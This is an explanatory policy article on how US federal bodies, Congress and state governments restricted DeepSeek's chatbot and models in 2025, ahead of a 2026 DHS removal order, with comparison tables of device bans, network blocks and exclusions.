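# Government restrictions on DeepSeek before the 2026 US ban in civilian agencies

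## What is DeepSeek, and what can a government restrict?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It makes large language models, the software behind chatbots, and offers a free chatbot under its own name. In late January 2025 that chatbot became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and within days public bodies there and abroad began to keep it off their phones and computers. Some only warned their staff, while others wrote binding rules, and by the end of 2025 Congress had passed legislation. The measures vary widely in what they forbid, partly because a person can use a DeepSeek model without opening DeepSeek's app.

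Liang Wenfeng, an electronic engineer, founded DeepSeek in 2023 with profits from his hedge fund, High Flyer (also written High-Flyer), which uses mathematics and AI to make investment decisions. Griessel (2026) adds in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* that High Flyer stockpiled Nvidia chips before US export controls took effect in 2022, and that DeepSeek later used the computing cluster built from them.

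DeepSeek's official owner was a partnership in Ningbo, mostly held by Liang, according to a congressional report that CyberScoop covered. Reference works usually list High Flyer as the owner, which is close enough for most purposes. The report said High Flyer had put in at least $420 million, and it described DeepSeek and High Flyer as "an integrated ecosystem under Liang's control". Anyone drafting a rule against DeepSeek therefore has to decide whether to name High Flyer too, as Congress did in the defense law of December 2025.

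Outside investors arrived only in 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that investors in the second funding round, including the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the state-owned carrier China Mobile, together hold 17.3 percent of the company. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, cites media reports that state capital supplied 27 percent of that round, and finds that Liang still controls the company. If the reports are right, the state holds a little under 5 percent of DeepSeek through the round. The investors' joint vehicle dates from August 2026, so this stake cannot explain restrictions that governments adopted before then.

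DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it widely known, on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through intermediate steps before it gives an answer. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) rated R1 on par with o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. It offered R1 to the public on its website and to programmers through a paid interface. It also released the model for download under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell it. DeepSeek's phone app had come out on January 10, running on an earlier model, V3. On January 27 the app passed ChatGPT to become the top free app on Apple's US store, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value the same day, which Griessel calls the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. Investors feared that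 cheaper models would need fewer of its chips.

### Three ways to use a DeepSeek model

An official can use a DeepSeek model to summarize a memo in three ways, and where the memo ends up depends on which one the official uses.

The quickest way to use DeepSeek is through its hosted service, meaning its own app, website or programming interface. The official pastes in the memo, the text travels to DeepSeek's servers in China, and the summary comes back. Fortune (2025) reported in early February 2025 that the company's privacy policy acknowledged storing data on servers in China. In the version of February 10, 2026, DeepSeek (2026) says that it directly collects, processes and stores users' personal data there. It keeps what a user types for as long as the account exists, lets companies in its group process the data for purposes that include training models, and reserves the right to share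 data with public authorities. American chatbot companies have similar clauses in their policies, but other governments worry about which authorities DeepSeek might share data with.

A software firm can use DeepSeek's programming interface to build an app that sends each request to DeepSeek and shows the reply under the firm's own name, so users may not know that DeepSeek receives what they type. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover these users, and leaves it to the firm to tell them what happens to their data.

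An agency can use a model with open weights without sending the memo to China. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, defines a model's weights as "the learned parameters determining how models process information". They are stored as a very large file of numbers. The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, keeps that file private, and users can only send questions to the model. DeepSeek publishes the file, so an agency can download it, load it onto its own server and disconnect the server from the internet. The model can still summarize the memo without the memo leaving the building.

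Few officials could set this up alone. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters and needs many specialized chips, although the company also published six much smaller models alongside R1. An agency without the hardware can rent it, but then the memo goes to the cloud company's data center. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 this way, running it on cloud-based Nvidia chips.

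Christakis argues in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that running the model locally ends the flow of data to China, and with it the exposure to Chinese laws that compel disclosure. But local use does not change the model itself. Security testers have reported that DeepSeek's models are easy to trick and tend to repeat Chinese government positions. If these problems come from the weights, they will occur on any server.

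The remaining route is a product that another company has built on the weights, such as a search tool or a writing assistant that the agency already pays for. The memo goes to the vendor's servers or its cloud provider's, and DeepSeek receives nothing. The official may not know which model the product uses, since nothing on the screen has to mention it. Such products are common. Between November 2024 and November 2025, DeepSeek's models were the most-used open-weight family on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. Vendors and hobbyists also retrain the weights and publish the results. Christakis reports that a search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, returned over 1,000 derivatives. Unless a rule defines what counts as a DeepSeek product, the agency has to guess whether the rule covers a heavily retrained derivative.

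### What each kind of restriction stops

Advice is the mildest measure. Regulators in countries such as Lithuania, Luxembourg and the Netherlands warned people not to enter personal or sensitive data into the chatbot. Such a warning does not prevent our official from pasting in the memo.

A device ban is a rule against installing or using a product on equipment that a public body owns or issues. Virginia's order of early 2025 is typical. It forbids state employees to download or use DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices, and contractors to do so on equipment the state owns or leases, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Such a ban stops an official from using the app on an office phone but not on a personal one, though rules on handling documents may still forbid copying a work memo onto the personal phone.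 Even the 2026 order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) does not cover private computers or personal use, as Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) notes.

Virginia's order also forbids anyone to use DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks, even on a visitor's own phone. A network block can enforce such a rule by refusing connections to DeepSeek's addresses, including from people who have never read the rule. But the block covers only that network, so an official can still reach DeepSeek by switching their phone to mobile data. It also doesn't prevent the use of model weights already on an agency server, or of a vendor's product that runs DeepSeek's model at a different address.

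Exclusion bars a public body from buying a product, or from buying anything from a given supplier. It leaves a gap with DeepSeek, whose app and weights are free, because an official who installs the app has bought nothing. Exclusion matters much more for paid use of the programming interface and for other companies' products, provided that the rule covers them.

A removal rule requires an agency to take a product out of systems that already contain it. For an app, this means deleting it from phones. For a model inside purchased software, the agency must first find out that the model is there, usually by asking the vendor, and then find a replacement. A removal rule also needs to be paired with a ban on installing the product, because deleting an app does not prevent someone from installing it again.

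All of these bind public bodies and the people who work for them, whereas suspending an app for the public affects everyone in a country. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended its service under pressure from the privacy regulator and resumed it within ten weeks. Italy's regulator imposed a ban that was still in force a year later, but people in Italy who already had the app reported that it kept working.

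The table applies each measure, by itself and in its plain form, to four ways of getting the memo summarized.

| Measure | DeepSeek's app on an office phone | DeepSeek's app on the official's own phone, using mobile data | Open weights on the agency's server | A vendor's product built on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Discourages it | Discourages it | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
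| Device ban | Stops it | No effect | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
| Network block | Stops it on the office network | No effect | No effect once the agency has the file | No effect |
| Exclusion | No effect, since the app is free | No effect | Stops only paid help with it | Stops new purchases, if the rule covers such products |
| Removal | Deletes the app | No effect | Deletes the model | Takes the product out, if the rule covers such products |
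| Suspension for the public | Stops new downloads | Stops new downloads | No effect | No effect |

The wording in the two right-hand columns matters a lot. A ban on "the DeepSeek app" clearly doesn't cover the weights. A ban on all of DeepSeek's AI, which is how Inside Global Tech summarizes Virginia's order, would, read literally, cover a downloaded model on a state-owned server, even though no text would leave the state. Drafters who worry only about data reaching China have little reason to go that far, but those who distrust the model itself do. They also have a reason to restrict its use in other companies' products, where it is hardest to find.

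### Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok

American officials had used most of these tools against foreign technology before. In September 2017 DHS directed civilian agencies to find and remove antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, because antivirus programs have deep access to a computer and Russian intelligence might exploit it. The directive covered Kaspersky's branded products but not Kaspersky code inside other companies' software. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) grew out of that episode, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The act created a council of agencies that identifies risky suppliers and recommends exclusion or removal. The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue orders for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defense systems and the Director of National Intelligence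 for intelligence systems. Congress used purchasing rules against Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 bars agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and four other Chinese companies, and from contracting with firms that rely on such equipment in their own operations. Bidders must declare whether they supply or use such equipment, and contracting rules from OPM, the federal personnel office, now include that declaration in a single provision on security prohibitions and exclusions. The restriction on TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, was close to a pure device ban. In December 2022 Congress ordered the app off federal government devices, but the public could still use it, as could officials on their own phones.

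This history leads to a DHS order, dated July 24, 2026 and published on October 20, that uses FASCSA to make federal civilian agencies stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the official notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

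## What did the US Navy and other federal bodies do in early 2025?

The earliest federal restriction to make the news was an email that someone in the US Navy sent to "shipmates" on January 24, 2025, four days after DeepSeek released R1. CNBC's *U.S. Navy bans use of DeepSeek due to 'security and ethical concerns'* (2025) made the text public on January 28. The sender told recipients not to download, install or use the model "in any capacity", and called it "imperative" that they not use it "for any work-related tasks or personal use". The sender cited "potential security and ethical concerns associated with the model's origin and usage".

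Read literally, this instruction goes further than almost anything other federal bodies adopted in the following weeks. It would forbid a sailor from opening the app at home on a personal phone. Because the sender wrote of "the DeepSeek model", it would also forbid running the open weights on a laptop with no internet connection, where no data could reach China. The passages CNBC quoted don't explain what the ethical concerns were.

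The warning drew on an advisory from the cyber workforce manager of a division of the Naval Air Warfare Center, which develops and tests equipment for naval aviation. A Navy spokesperson confirmed to CNBC that the email was genuine and linked it to the generative AI policy of the Department of the Navy's chief information officer. CNBC presented the email as a ban on DeepSeek, and other outlets did the same.

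The Navy soon disputed that reading. According to TechSpot (2025), a Navy official told Business Insider that the email went to fewer than 40 people and then circulated more widely, and that DeepSeek fell under 2023 guidance telling service members not to use generative AI tools, including ChatGPT. On January 29, a Navy spokesman, Commander Tim Hawkins, gave much the same account to Stars and Stripes (2025), a newspaper for the US military. He wrote that the email reminded sailors of a standing rule against "publicly accessible, open-source AI programs or systems" and mentioned DeepSeek only as the latest example.

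The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. They agree on the email's text and connect it with the existing policy, but differ on how many people it was meant for and whether it created a new rule.

The Navy's account of how many people received the memo is more likely to be right than CNBC's. CNBC inferred that it was an all-hands memo from the name of the distribution list, OpNav, which it spelled out as "Operational Navy". The Navy normally uses that abbreviation for the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, its headquarters staff, so even a message to everyone on such a list would have missed most sailors. The figure of fewer than 40 comes from an unnamed official whose employer wanted to play the story down, but the Navy could at least count the addresses.

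Whether the rule was new depends on what the 2023 guidance contained.

### The 2023 guidance

The guidance is a memo by Jane Rathbun, then the department's acting chief information officer. A later message to the Marine Corps dates it to September 6, 2023. Federal News Network, a news outlet for federal employees, reported that Rathbun thought language models could transform the Navy's work, but warned that they save every prompt, so a careless user could release sensitive or classified information. She told users to check facts and sources, and to test model-written code outside live systems. She also held the leaders of each organization responsible for vulnerabilities that their users created.

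Her strongest passage on commercial models named three American ones: ChatGPT, Bard (from Google) and LLaMA (from Meta). She wrote that the Navy did not recommend them for operational work until it had identified the necessary security controls and approved the models for controlled environments.

"Not recommended" is weaker than the prohibition that Hawkins described, and much weaker than "in any capacity". The passage also concerns military work and makes no distinction based on a developer's nationality, whereas the email extended to personal use and gave DeepSeek's origin as a reason to avoid it. The Navy could fairly say that it had adopted no new policy, but the email's sender had turned general caution about chatbots into a flat instruction about a single Chinese model.

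Rathbun's main worry applies to only some ways of using that model. DeepSeek's hosted service saves every prompt. A downloaded copy does not retain what a user types, because its weights do not change when it answers, although the software running it may keep a log. Hawkins's term "open-source" describes DeepSeek and LLaMA reasonably well but not ChatGPT, which the Navy official listed among the tools covered.

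The "Navy ban" was an internal email that applied existing guidance to DeepSeek in much stronger language. It was addressed to a few dozen people but read by many more. No Navy-wide order against DeepSeek from that month is public, and neither CNBC nor the Navy mentioned a penalty or a technical block. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026), an official message issued that January, still lists the guidance as a reference. Even three weeks after the Navy's correction, Inside Global Tech described the email as a memo to service members that prohibited DeepSeek's models.

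### The Pentagon's network block

Late on Tuesday, January 28, the day CNBC published its story, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, moved to block DeepSeek's website. Bloomberg's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek's chatbot for days before block* (2025) reported that employees had by then been connecting to the service from work computers for at least two days. Its sources were a defense official and a second person, both anonymous. The second person said the agency acted after defense officials raised concerns that Pentagon workers were using the tool. Nobody reported that any particular document had leaked.

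The agency published no order and did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Staff saw a "Website Blocked" screen that cited operational reasons, but some employees could still open the site on Wednesday.

Blocking a website cuts off only the hosted service, and DeepSeek's code was already on Pentagon workstations. Military personnel began downloading an earlier release in the fall of 2024, Bloomberg's second source said. Security teams raised no concern because they did not clearly see the connection to China. After R1 became famous, some of the military services began searching individual machines for code from Chinese chatbots and deleting it. These deletions came well before DHS ordered removal at civilian agencies in 2026.

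Nicolas Chaillan, founder and chief executive of the software platform Ask Sage, told Bloomberg that thousands of defense personnel were using DeepSeek through the platform, which the department had authorized. He was selling the product, so the figure deserves some caution. He also said that the platform did not connect users directly to Chinese servers. The Pentagon was blocking DeepSeek's website at the same time. Blocking the website while allowing the models is consistent if the danger lies in sending data to China, but it makes little sense if the danger lies in the model's origin, which the Navy email also cited.

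The Air Force had no specific guidance on DeepSeek, but it already prohibited staff from putting certain sensitive information into commercial AI systems without approval. In a June 2024 memo, the Army had warned of problems with generative AI involving privacy, security and control over what the tools produce. It asked commands to develop their own rules but discouraged them from banning the technology outright. Some service members were discussing an explicit ban on Chinese models, according to correspondence that Bloomberg reviewed. Congress did not impose a rule on the whole Defense Department until December 2025.

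In a letter of February 10, published by the Office of Senator Budd (2025), four senators asked the Pentagon's acting chief information officer how many employees had connected to Chinese servers through DeepSeek. The senators were the Republicans Ted Budd, Eric Schmitt and Tommy Tuberville and the Democrat Mark Kelly. They also asked whether the app had been removed from all the department's devices, whether anyone in China could have extracted sensitive information, and what had happened to the employees involved. Citing a 2023 report by the department's inspector general on mobile apps, they suggested that such misuse might not be isolated. They asked for answers by March 4. No public reply is known, though anyone judging the danger would need those answers.

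### The House and the Senate

Congress runs its own computer systems, and its two chambers acted separately. On January 30 the House's chief administrative officer, whose office manages technology for members and staff, notified congressional offices that DeepSeek was "under review" and "currently unauthorized for official House use". Axios obtained the notice, and the news agency Report repeated Axios's quotation in *Axios: US Congress bans staff use of DeepSeek* (2025). Staff could not install DeepSeek on official phones, computers or tablets, and the House restricted its functions on those devices.

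Under the notice, House devices with DeepSeek installed also faced restricted access to the chamber's IT resources until the user uninstalled it, according to *House Offices Warned to Not Use DeepSeek* (Richman, 2025).

The officer cited malware as the reason, telling staff in the notice that "threat actors are already exploiting DeepSeek to deliver malicious software and infect devices". This risk is separate from that of a Chinese company holding staffers' prompts, and moving DeepSeek's servers to the United States would not remove it.

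The House had also limited American AI products. In 2023 the same office allowed staff to use only the paid version of ChatGPT, and only for certain tasks, and in April 2024 it told them not to use Microsoft's Copilot. It began blocking ByteDance's apps in August 2024. The DeepSeek notice was thus partly routine, because the office tends to restrict new tools before reviewing them. In June 2025 Axios' *Scoop: WhatsApp banned on House staffers' devices* (2025) still listed DeepSeek among the products under "at least partial bans".

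On February 10, the Senate's chief information officer announced a block on DeepSeek "on the Senate network and mobile devices" in a bulletin that Axios (2025) obtained. The bulletin went to chiefs of staff, system administrators and other office managers. The officer wrote that the Senate was blocking DeepSeek because it stores information such as passwords and dates of birth on servers outside the United States and keeps users' data after they unsubscribe.

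### NASA, Commerce, Energy and other civilian agencies

Federal law makes the head of each agency responsible for the security of that agency's information systems, so an agency's technology officials could restrict DeepSeek without waiting for Congress or the White House. In January 2025, no government-wide rule required civilian agencies to do anything about DeepSeek, but several acted within days.

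On January 31, NASA's chief artificial intelligence officer told all personnel not to use DeepSeek's products or services with "NASA's data and information", or on any government-provided device or network. The reason was that DeepSeek's servers operate outside the United States, which raised "national security and privacy concerns". The agency's security operations center had already blocked DeepSeek on the devices and networks it managed, according to CNBC's *NASA becomes latest federal agency to block China's DeepSeek* (2025).

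Because NASA's rule covers "NASA's data", it applies in cases that a device ban would miss. An engineer who pastes an agency memo into DeepSeek on a private phone, over mobile data, breaks the rule even though no NASA equipment is involved. NASA can't block that connection, so it relies on the engineer to know and follow the rule. The engineer may still use DeepSeek on the same phone for personal purposes, such as asking for a recipe, which the Navy email, read literally, would have forbidden.

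Other departments relied on technical blocks and said little in public. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*, from June 2025, gives the best account of them. The Department of Agriculture had blocked DeepSeek since January 28 through a Microsoft security service that controls access to cloud applications. A spokesperson said the department bars DeepSeek along with other public AI sites, based on risk levels that Microsoft assigns. Because the department applied a general filter, its block had little to do with China.

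The Department of Transportation formally blocked DeepSeek on January 30. Such a block stops only the web addresses on its list, and the department at first had trouble covering all of DeepSeek's.

A former Treasury official told FedScoop that the department didn't need to single out DeepSeek because existing controls on its IT supply chain would have prevented staff from using it. That is plausible for an app on a managed phone, if staff can install only approved software, but less obviously true of a website that anyone can open in a browser. FedScoop reports no test of the claim.

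Over several weeks in February and March, the Commerce Department's bureaus told staff that DeepSeek was banned on government devices. One mass email called DeepSeek "broadly prohibited" on all government-furnished equipment and told staff, "Do not download, view, access any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek." Freifeld (2025), in *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*, reported the email on March 17, citing two people familiar with the matter and a copy seen by Reuters. The department did not immediately comment.

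As written, the ban on viewing "websites related to DeepSeek" is broad enough to stop an export-control analyst from reading the company's technical papers on an office computer. Commerce also houses CAISI, which later evaluated DeepSeek's models on rented cloud hardware. The email is about office equipment, so it does not necessarily rule out such evaluations, but it does not provide for them either.

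The Department of Energy blocked DeepSeek as soon as the technology came out in January, according to a former official. In March, its chief information officer signed a memo to the department's other information officers. A spokesperson told FedScoop that DeepSeek and its products were "not authorized to be accessed or used on DOE assets" or on personal devices that connect to a department network. Staff had to report any violation to their local security chief. The memo allowed conditional exceptions for AI research and development at the national laboratories. Scientists need to run a rival's model to test how capable it is or how easily it produces harmful output.

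The Department of Energy's restrictions also affected people outside the government. In *DeepSeek Access Restrictions Memo August 2025*, Ewart and Nomura (2025) told University of Idaho employees that the department prohibited DeepSeek's models, including downloadable open weights, on its own devices and on any equipment bought with its money or connected, even indirectly, to its network. To protect its eligibility for research funding, the university blocked DeepSeek's website and programming interface across its networks and told staff to delete any copies of the models they had downloaded. The block also applied to faculty without federal grants, though the department's rule, as Ewart and Nomura describe it, covered only particular equipment.

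A university memo is the clearest evidence that an agency had extended its rule to DeepSeek's model weights by the summer of 2025. However, the memo is the university's description of federal guidance that may be newer than the March memo. A spokesperson quoted by FedScoop described the March memo only as covering "DeepSeek and its products".

### The National Security Council review

The White House could have replaced these separate rules with a common one. On January 28, the day of the Pentagon block, press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the National Security Council was reviewing DeepSeek's implications. Reuters reported that she did not say what the review would involve or whether any action would follow. Her other remarks and President Trump's were mostly about competition. Both called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, and Trump added that a cheaper way to build AI could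 be "very much a positive development".

The review has no known public result. Inside Global Tech noted on February 18 that the White House had released nothing further. On February 21 Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the Office of Management and Budget, which sets technology policy for federal agencies. His letter, *Chairman Cotton to Director Vought* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025), urged an immediate ban on DeepSeek and other Chinese AI tools across the government. It also asked for any guidance the office had already circulated on AI from foreign adversaries. His request suggests that any such guidance was not well known.

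On March 7, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was considering banning DeepSeek's app from government devices, and its sources called the ban "likely", according to SiliconANGLE's *US could ban DeepSeek's app on government devices* (2025). DealStreetAsia's *US looking to ban DeepSeek from government devices* adds that officials were also considering banning it from app stores and limiting how American cloud companies could offer DeepSeek's models to customers. Limits on cloud companies would have affected the open weights as well as DeepSeek's own service, so they would have gone well beyond what most agencies had done. But the reports describe options under discussion, and in late June members of Congress were still proposing a law to keep DeepSeek off government devices.

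The Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, part of the Office of Management and Budget, conducted a review that a former White House AI official described to FedScoop as very informal. Some White House staff asked a number of agencies whether anyone was using DeepSeek, and nothing significant came of it. Another FedScoop source had received nothing from the office about DeepSeek.

### What the patchwork left open

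In the spring of 2025, rules on DeepSeek differed from one federal body to another. The table shows how far each measure reached beyond office phones and computers, based on its public wording.

| Body | Date in 2025 | Instrument | Personal phone | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | January 24 | Email to fewer than 40 people, later forwarded | Covered, even for private use | Covered by the words "the DeepSeek model" |
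| Pentagon networks | January 28 | Network block | Not covered | Not covered |
| Agriculture | January 28 | Block through a Microsoft service | Not covered | Not covered |
| House | January 30 | Notice and device restrictions | Covered for official work | Unclear |
| Transportation | January 30 | Block on web addresses | Not covered | Not covered |
| NASA | January 31 | Memo and network block | Covered if NASA's data is involved | Unclear, though "products" could include them |
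| Senate | February 10 | Block and bulletin | Not covered | Not covered |
| Commerce | February to March | Emails from bureaus | Not covered | Unclear |
| Energy | March | Memo, after a block in January | Covered if the phone connects to the department's network | Covered by August, according to the University of Idaho |

The table omits vendors' products built on DeepSeek's weights because none of the quoted wording mentions them. The measures also did not expressly bar agencies from buying such products.

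Most civilian agencies had no published rule. Press reports name six civilian agencies with some kind of restriction, counting the Treasury, out of roughly two dozen large federal agencies. The Department of Justice declined to comment to FedScoop, and several others did not reply. Some of them probably had blocks that they never announced, since Agriculture's became known only when a reporter asked. But contractors can't follow a rule they have never seen, and an employee who meets an unexplained "Website Blocked" screen may switch to a private phone. Civilian agencies received a common rule only through the DHS order, which The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reported the day before the order's publication.

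There is little evidence of how much federal staff used DeepSeek, and it is mixed. The Department of Agriculture recorded a single attempt to reach the service between late January and June 2025, and FedScoop concluded that federal workers rarely sought it out. But Pentagon staff used the website for days, and some had downloaded code months earlier. If Chaillan's figure is right, thousands there also had access to the models through Ask Sage.

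The difference may be real, but the two counts also measure different things. Agriculture's count starts when the block began, and the department did not say whether anyone had tried to use DeepSeek before then. Curious officials might well have opened the app on January 27, when it reached the top of Apple's chart. The count also leaves out private phones and any product that ran DeepSeek's models under another name. One attempt in five months shows little more than that the department's staff were not trying to get past the filter.

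A former government official argued to FedScoop that DeepSeek was already restricted and that federal employees who did use it may have had good reasons. Congress would do more good, the official said, by giving staff better AI tools so that they had no need to turn to "worse Chinese models in the first place". This is reasonable for an employee who only wants a memo summarized and will use whatever free tool is at hand. But better tools would not address DeepSeek models built into purchased software, because the staff who use that software never chose DeepSeek.

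## How did US states restrict DeepSeek?

State governments moved about as fast as federal agencies and were usually more open about it. On January 31, 2025, the day of NASA's memo, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered officials to add six apps to the state's list of prohibited technologies. They were the chatbot DeepSeek, the social media apps RedNote (known in China as Xiaohongshu) and ByteDance's Lemon8, and the investing apps Webull, Tiger Brokers and Moomoo. State employees and contractors may not use any of them on state-owned devices or on personal devices that they use for work, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (2025). An official who reads work email on a private phone therefore can't keep DeepSeek on it, even for personal use.

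DeepSeek was the only AI developer Texas added to its prohibited technologies list that day. Abbott nevertheless presented the ban as covering AI and social media apps affiliated with China, and Fordham IPLJ's *TX, NY, VA, and IA State Governments Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* (2025) described it as applying to all of them. Texas did not add DeepSeek's competitors Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax until January 26, 2026, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas’ Prohibited Technologies List* (2026). For about a year, a Texas official who lost access to DeepSeek could have switched to Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, without using anything on the list.

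New York followed on February 10, when Governor Kathy Hochul barred DeepSeek from state-managed devices and networks over concerns about foreign surveillance and censorship, according to NY1's *Hochul issues ban on DeepSeek AI on government devices, networks* (2025). Virginia acted the next day. On February 19, Iowa's governor, Kim Reynolds, banned DeepSeek along with RedNote and Lemon8, building on a 2023 TikTok rule, according to KDSN Radio's *Iowa’s governor bans use of RedNote, Lemon8, DeepSeek in state government* (2025). Several other states had TikTok bans that they could copy or extend.

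### The appeal to governors

On March 3, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked governors to ban DeepSeek from all state devices and networks. They had just introduced a bill to do the same for federal devices. In their letter, which LaHood's office included in *LaHood, Gottheimer Urge U.S. Governors to Ban DeepSeek from Government Devices*, they warned that users unknowingly share contracts, documents and financial records with the Chinese Communist Party. Such sharing could happen only through the hosted service. They did not ask states to do anything about downloaded models or vendors' products that contain them.

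The letter went to 47 governors and the mayor of Washington, D.C., according to StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025). That number fits the press release, which listed Texas, New York and Virginia as the states that had already acted. The release omitted Iowa, so Reynolds presumably received the letter even though she had taken the requested action twelve days earlier.

Seven states restricted DeepSeek in March. Nebraska's governor signed an order on March 5, Tennessee and Arkansas announced bans on March 6, and North Dakota began its block on March 10. Oklahoma followed on March 21 and Alabama on March 26. South Dakota's restrictions covered contractors as well as state devices. The timing suggests that the letter helped, but Tennessee and North Dakota did not mention it in their announcements. Oklahoma acted after a review that its governor had ordered, and Kansas legislators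 had been working on a bill since early February.

On March 6, 2025, the attorneys general of 21 states also urged congressional leaders to pass the federal bill, in *Support for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*.

### How many states acted

At least 13 states had a statewide rule against DeepSeek by the end of 2025. StateTech listed 12 of them on April 14, 2025: Texas, New York, Virginia, Iowa, South Dakota, Nebraska, Tennessee, Arkansas, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Alabama and Kansas. The thirteenth is Georgia, where WSB-TV (2025) reported that Governor Brian Kemp had shared a memo from the Georgia Technology Authority ordering agencies to stop using the same six apps that Texas had restricted.

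Official documents confirm restrictions in seven of the 13 states: Texas, New York, Virginia, Tennessee, North Dakota, Kansas and Georgia. For the other six, the count relies on press reports.

BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* counts 17 or more states by adding North Carolina, Oregon, Nevada and Pennsylvania. In Pennsylvania, only the Treasury Department banned DeepSeek, so the ban is not statewide. The other three may well be correct, which would bring the total to 16, but BGR gives no date or order for any of them. It also wrongly names ByteDance as the owner of RedNote, which is a separate company.

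Louisiana is the hardest state to classify. The Office of the Governor of Louisiana's *Amended State Government's Use of AI*, an executive order of September 29, 2025, names DeepSeek only in its preamble. A clause there states that free software from the Chinese Communist Party should be "strictly prohibited", but the binding sections do not repeat this. They require agencies to get approval before using any AI, and they barred agencies from buying or licensing AI before December 15, 2025.

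The Louisiana governor's office nonetheless described the order in a press release as a ban on free AI tools from hostile foreign governments in schools, colleges and state agencies. But the text of the order requires Louisiana officials to get permission to use ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek. Given the preamble, permission for DeepSeek is unlikely, so the practical result may be much the same as in Texas. Louisiana is not included in the count of 13 because its order contains no binding rule specifically about DeepSeek.

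### Virginia's executive order

Governors issued most of the state bans. For example, the Office of the Governor of Virginia's *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025) sets out who must do what and by when. Its rules for staff, contractors and users of the state's wireless networks took effect immediately.

Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin signed the order on February 11, and anyone with DeepSeek on a state device had until the next day to delete it. The order required the Virginia Information Technologies Agency to restrict access to DeepSeek's websites and apps, and executive agencies to confirm in writing by February 18 that they had complied. Other parts of state government must also comply, but in whatever way suits their technology. The only exception is for public safety purposes that the state's public safety secretary certifies.

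Youngkin cited four findings by outside researchers. The app contained code that could send login information to China Mobile, and its iPhone version turned off a protection against sending unencrypted data. Researchers had also found an exposed DeepSeek database. Only the fourth finding concerned the model itself, which blocked none of the harmful prompts in tests by the networking company Cisco.

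Virginia's executive order probably does not cover a copy of the model on a state server. Inside Global Tech summarized the order as a ban on DeepSeek's AI, but the order's term is "application". An agency that downloads the model's weights has to run them with separate software, which usually isn't made by DeepSeek. Virginia Tech's *Commonwealth of Virginia Executive Order restricts access to DeepSeek* (2025) describes the order as covering DeepSeek's website and apps, and refers researchers who work with downloaded models to the university's computing center for guidance. This narrow reading isn't certain, because the order also describes DeepSeek as a large language model.

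George Mason University's *DeepSeek AI Ban on University Devices and Networks* (2025) explains that Virginians may still use DeepSeek for personal business on their own devices, away from university networks. This includes phones for which the university pays employees a stipend, whereas Texas's ban covers personal phones used for work. Virginia Tech goes further than Virginia's order requires by also forbidding the use of DeepSeek for university business on any device.

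### Technical blocks and prohibited lists

North Dakota's information technology department announced that it would block DeepSeek on state-issued devices from March 10 (NDIT, 2025). Its risk assessment found that DeepSeek collects large amounts of personal information, including what users type and their keystroke patterns, stores it in China, and shares and sells information to third parties without consent. The department also mentioned a January incident that had exposed more than a million records.

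The notice contains no penalties or exceptions and does not cover contractors' equipment or private phones. The department's block on the hosted service closely fits its stated reasons, since all the risks listed in the notice come from using that service.

Governor Bill Lee's administration added DeepSeek and Manus, another AI platform, to Tennessee's list of foreign-owned platforms prohibited on the state network, according to the Office of the Tennessee Governor's *Gov. Lee Bans Manus, DeepSeek AI Platforms on Tennessee State Network* (2025). Lee's statement also refers to state devices. The state objected to the platforms' data collection and security flaws, and also said that they put Chinese political values into their answers and produce biased output. A network ban only partly addresses these objections, because it would not prevent such output from a copy running on Tennessee's own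 server. The state described Manus as owned by Alibaba and noted that it had launched earlier the same day, which left little time to test it.

Oklahoma justified its restriction partly with an existing rule. State officials found that DeepSeek stores chat history, files and IP addresses in China, which violates the state chief information officer's data storage standard, according to Government Technology's *2 More States Ban DeepSeek From State Devices, Citing Risks*. The same argument would apply to other services that store this data in China.

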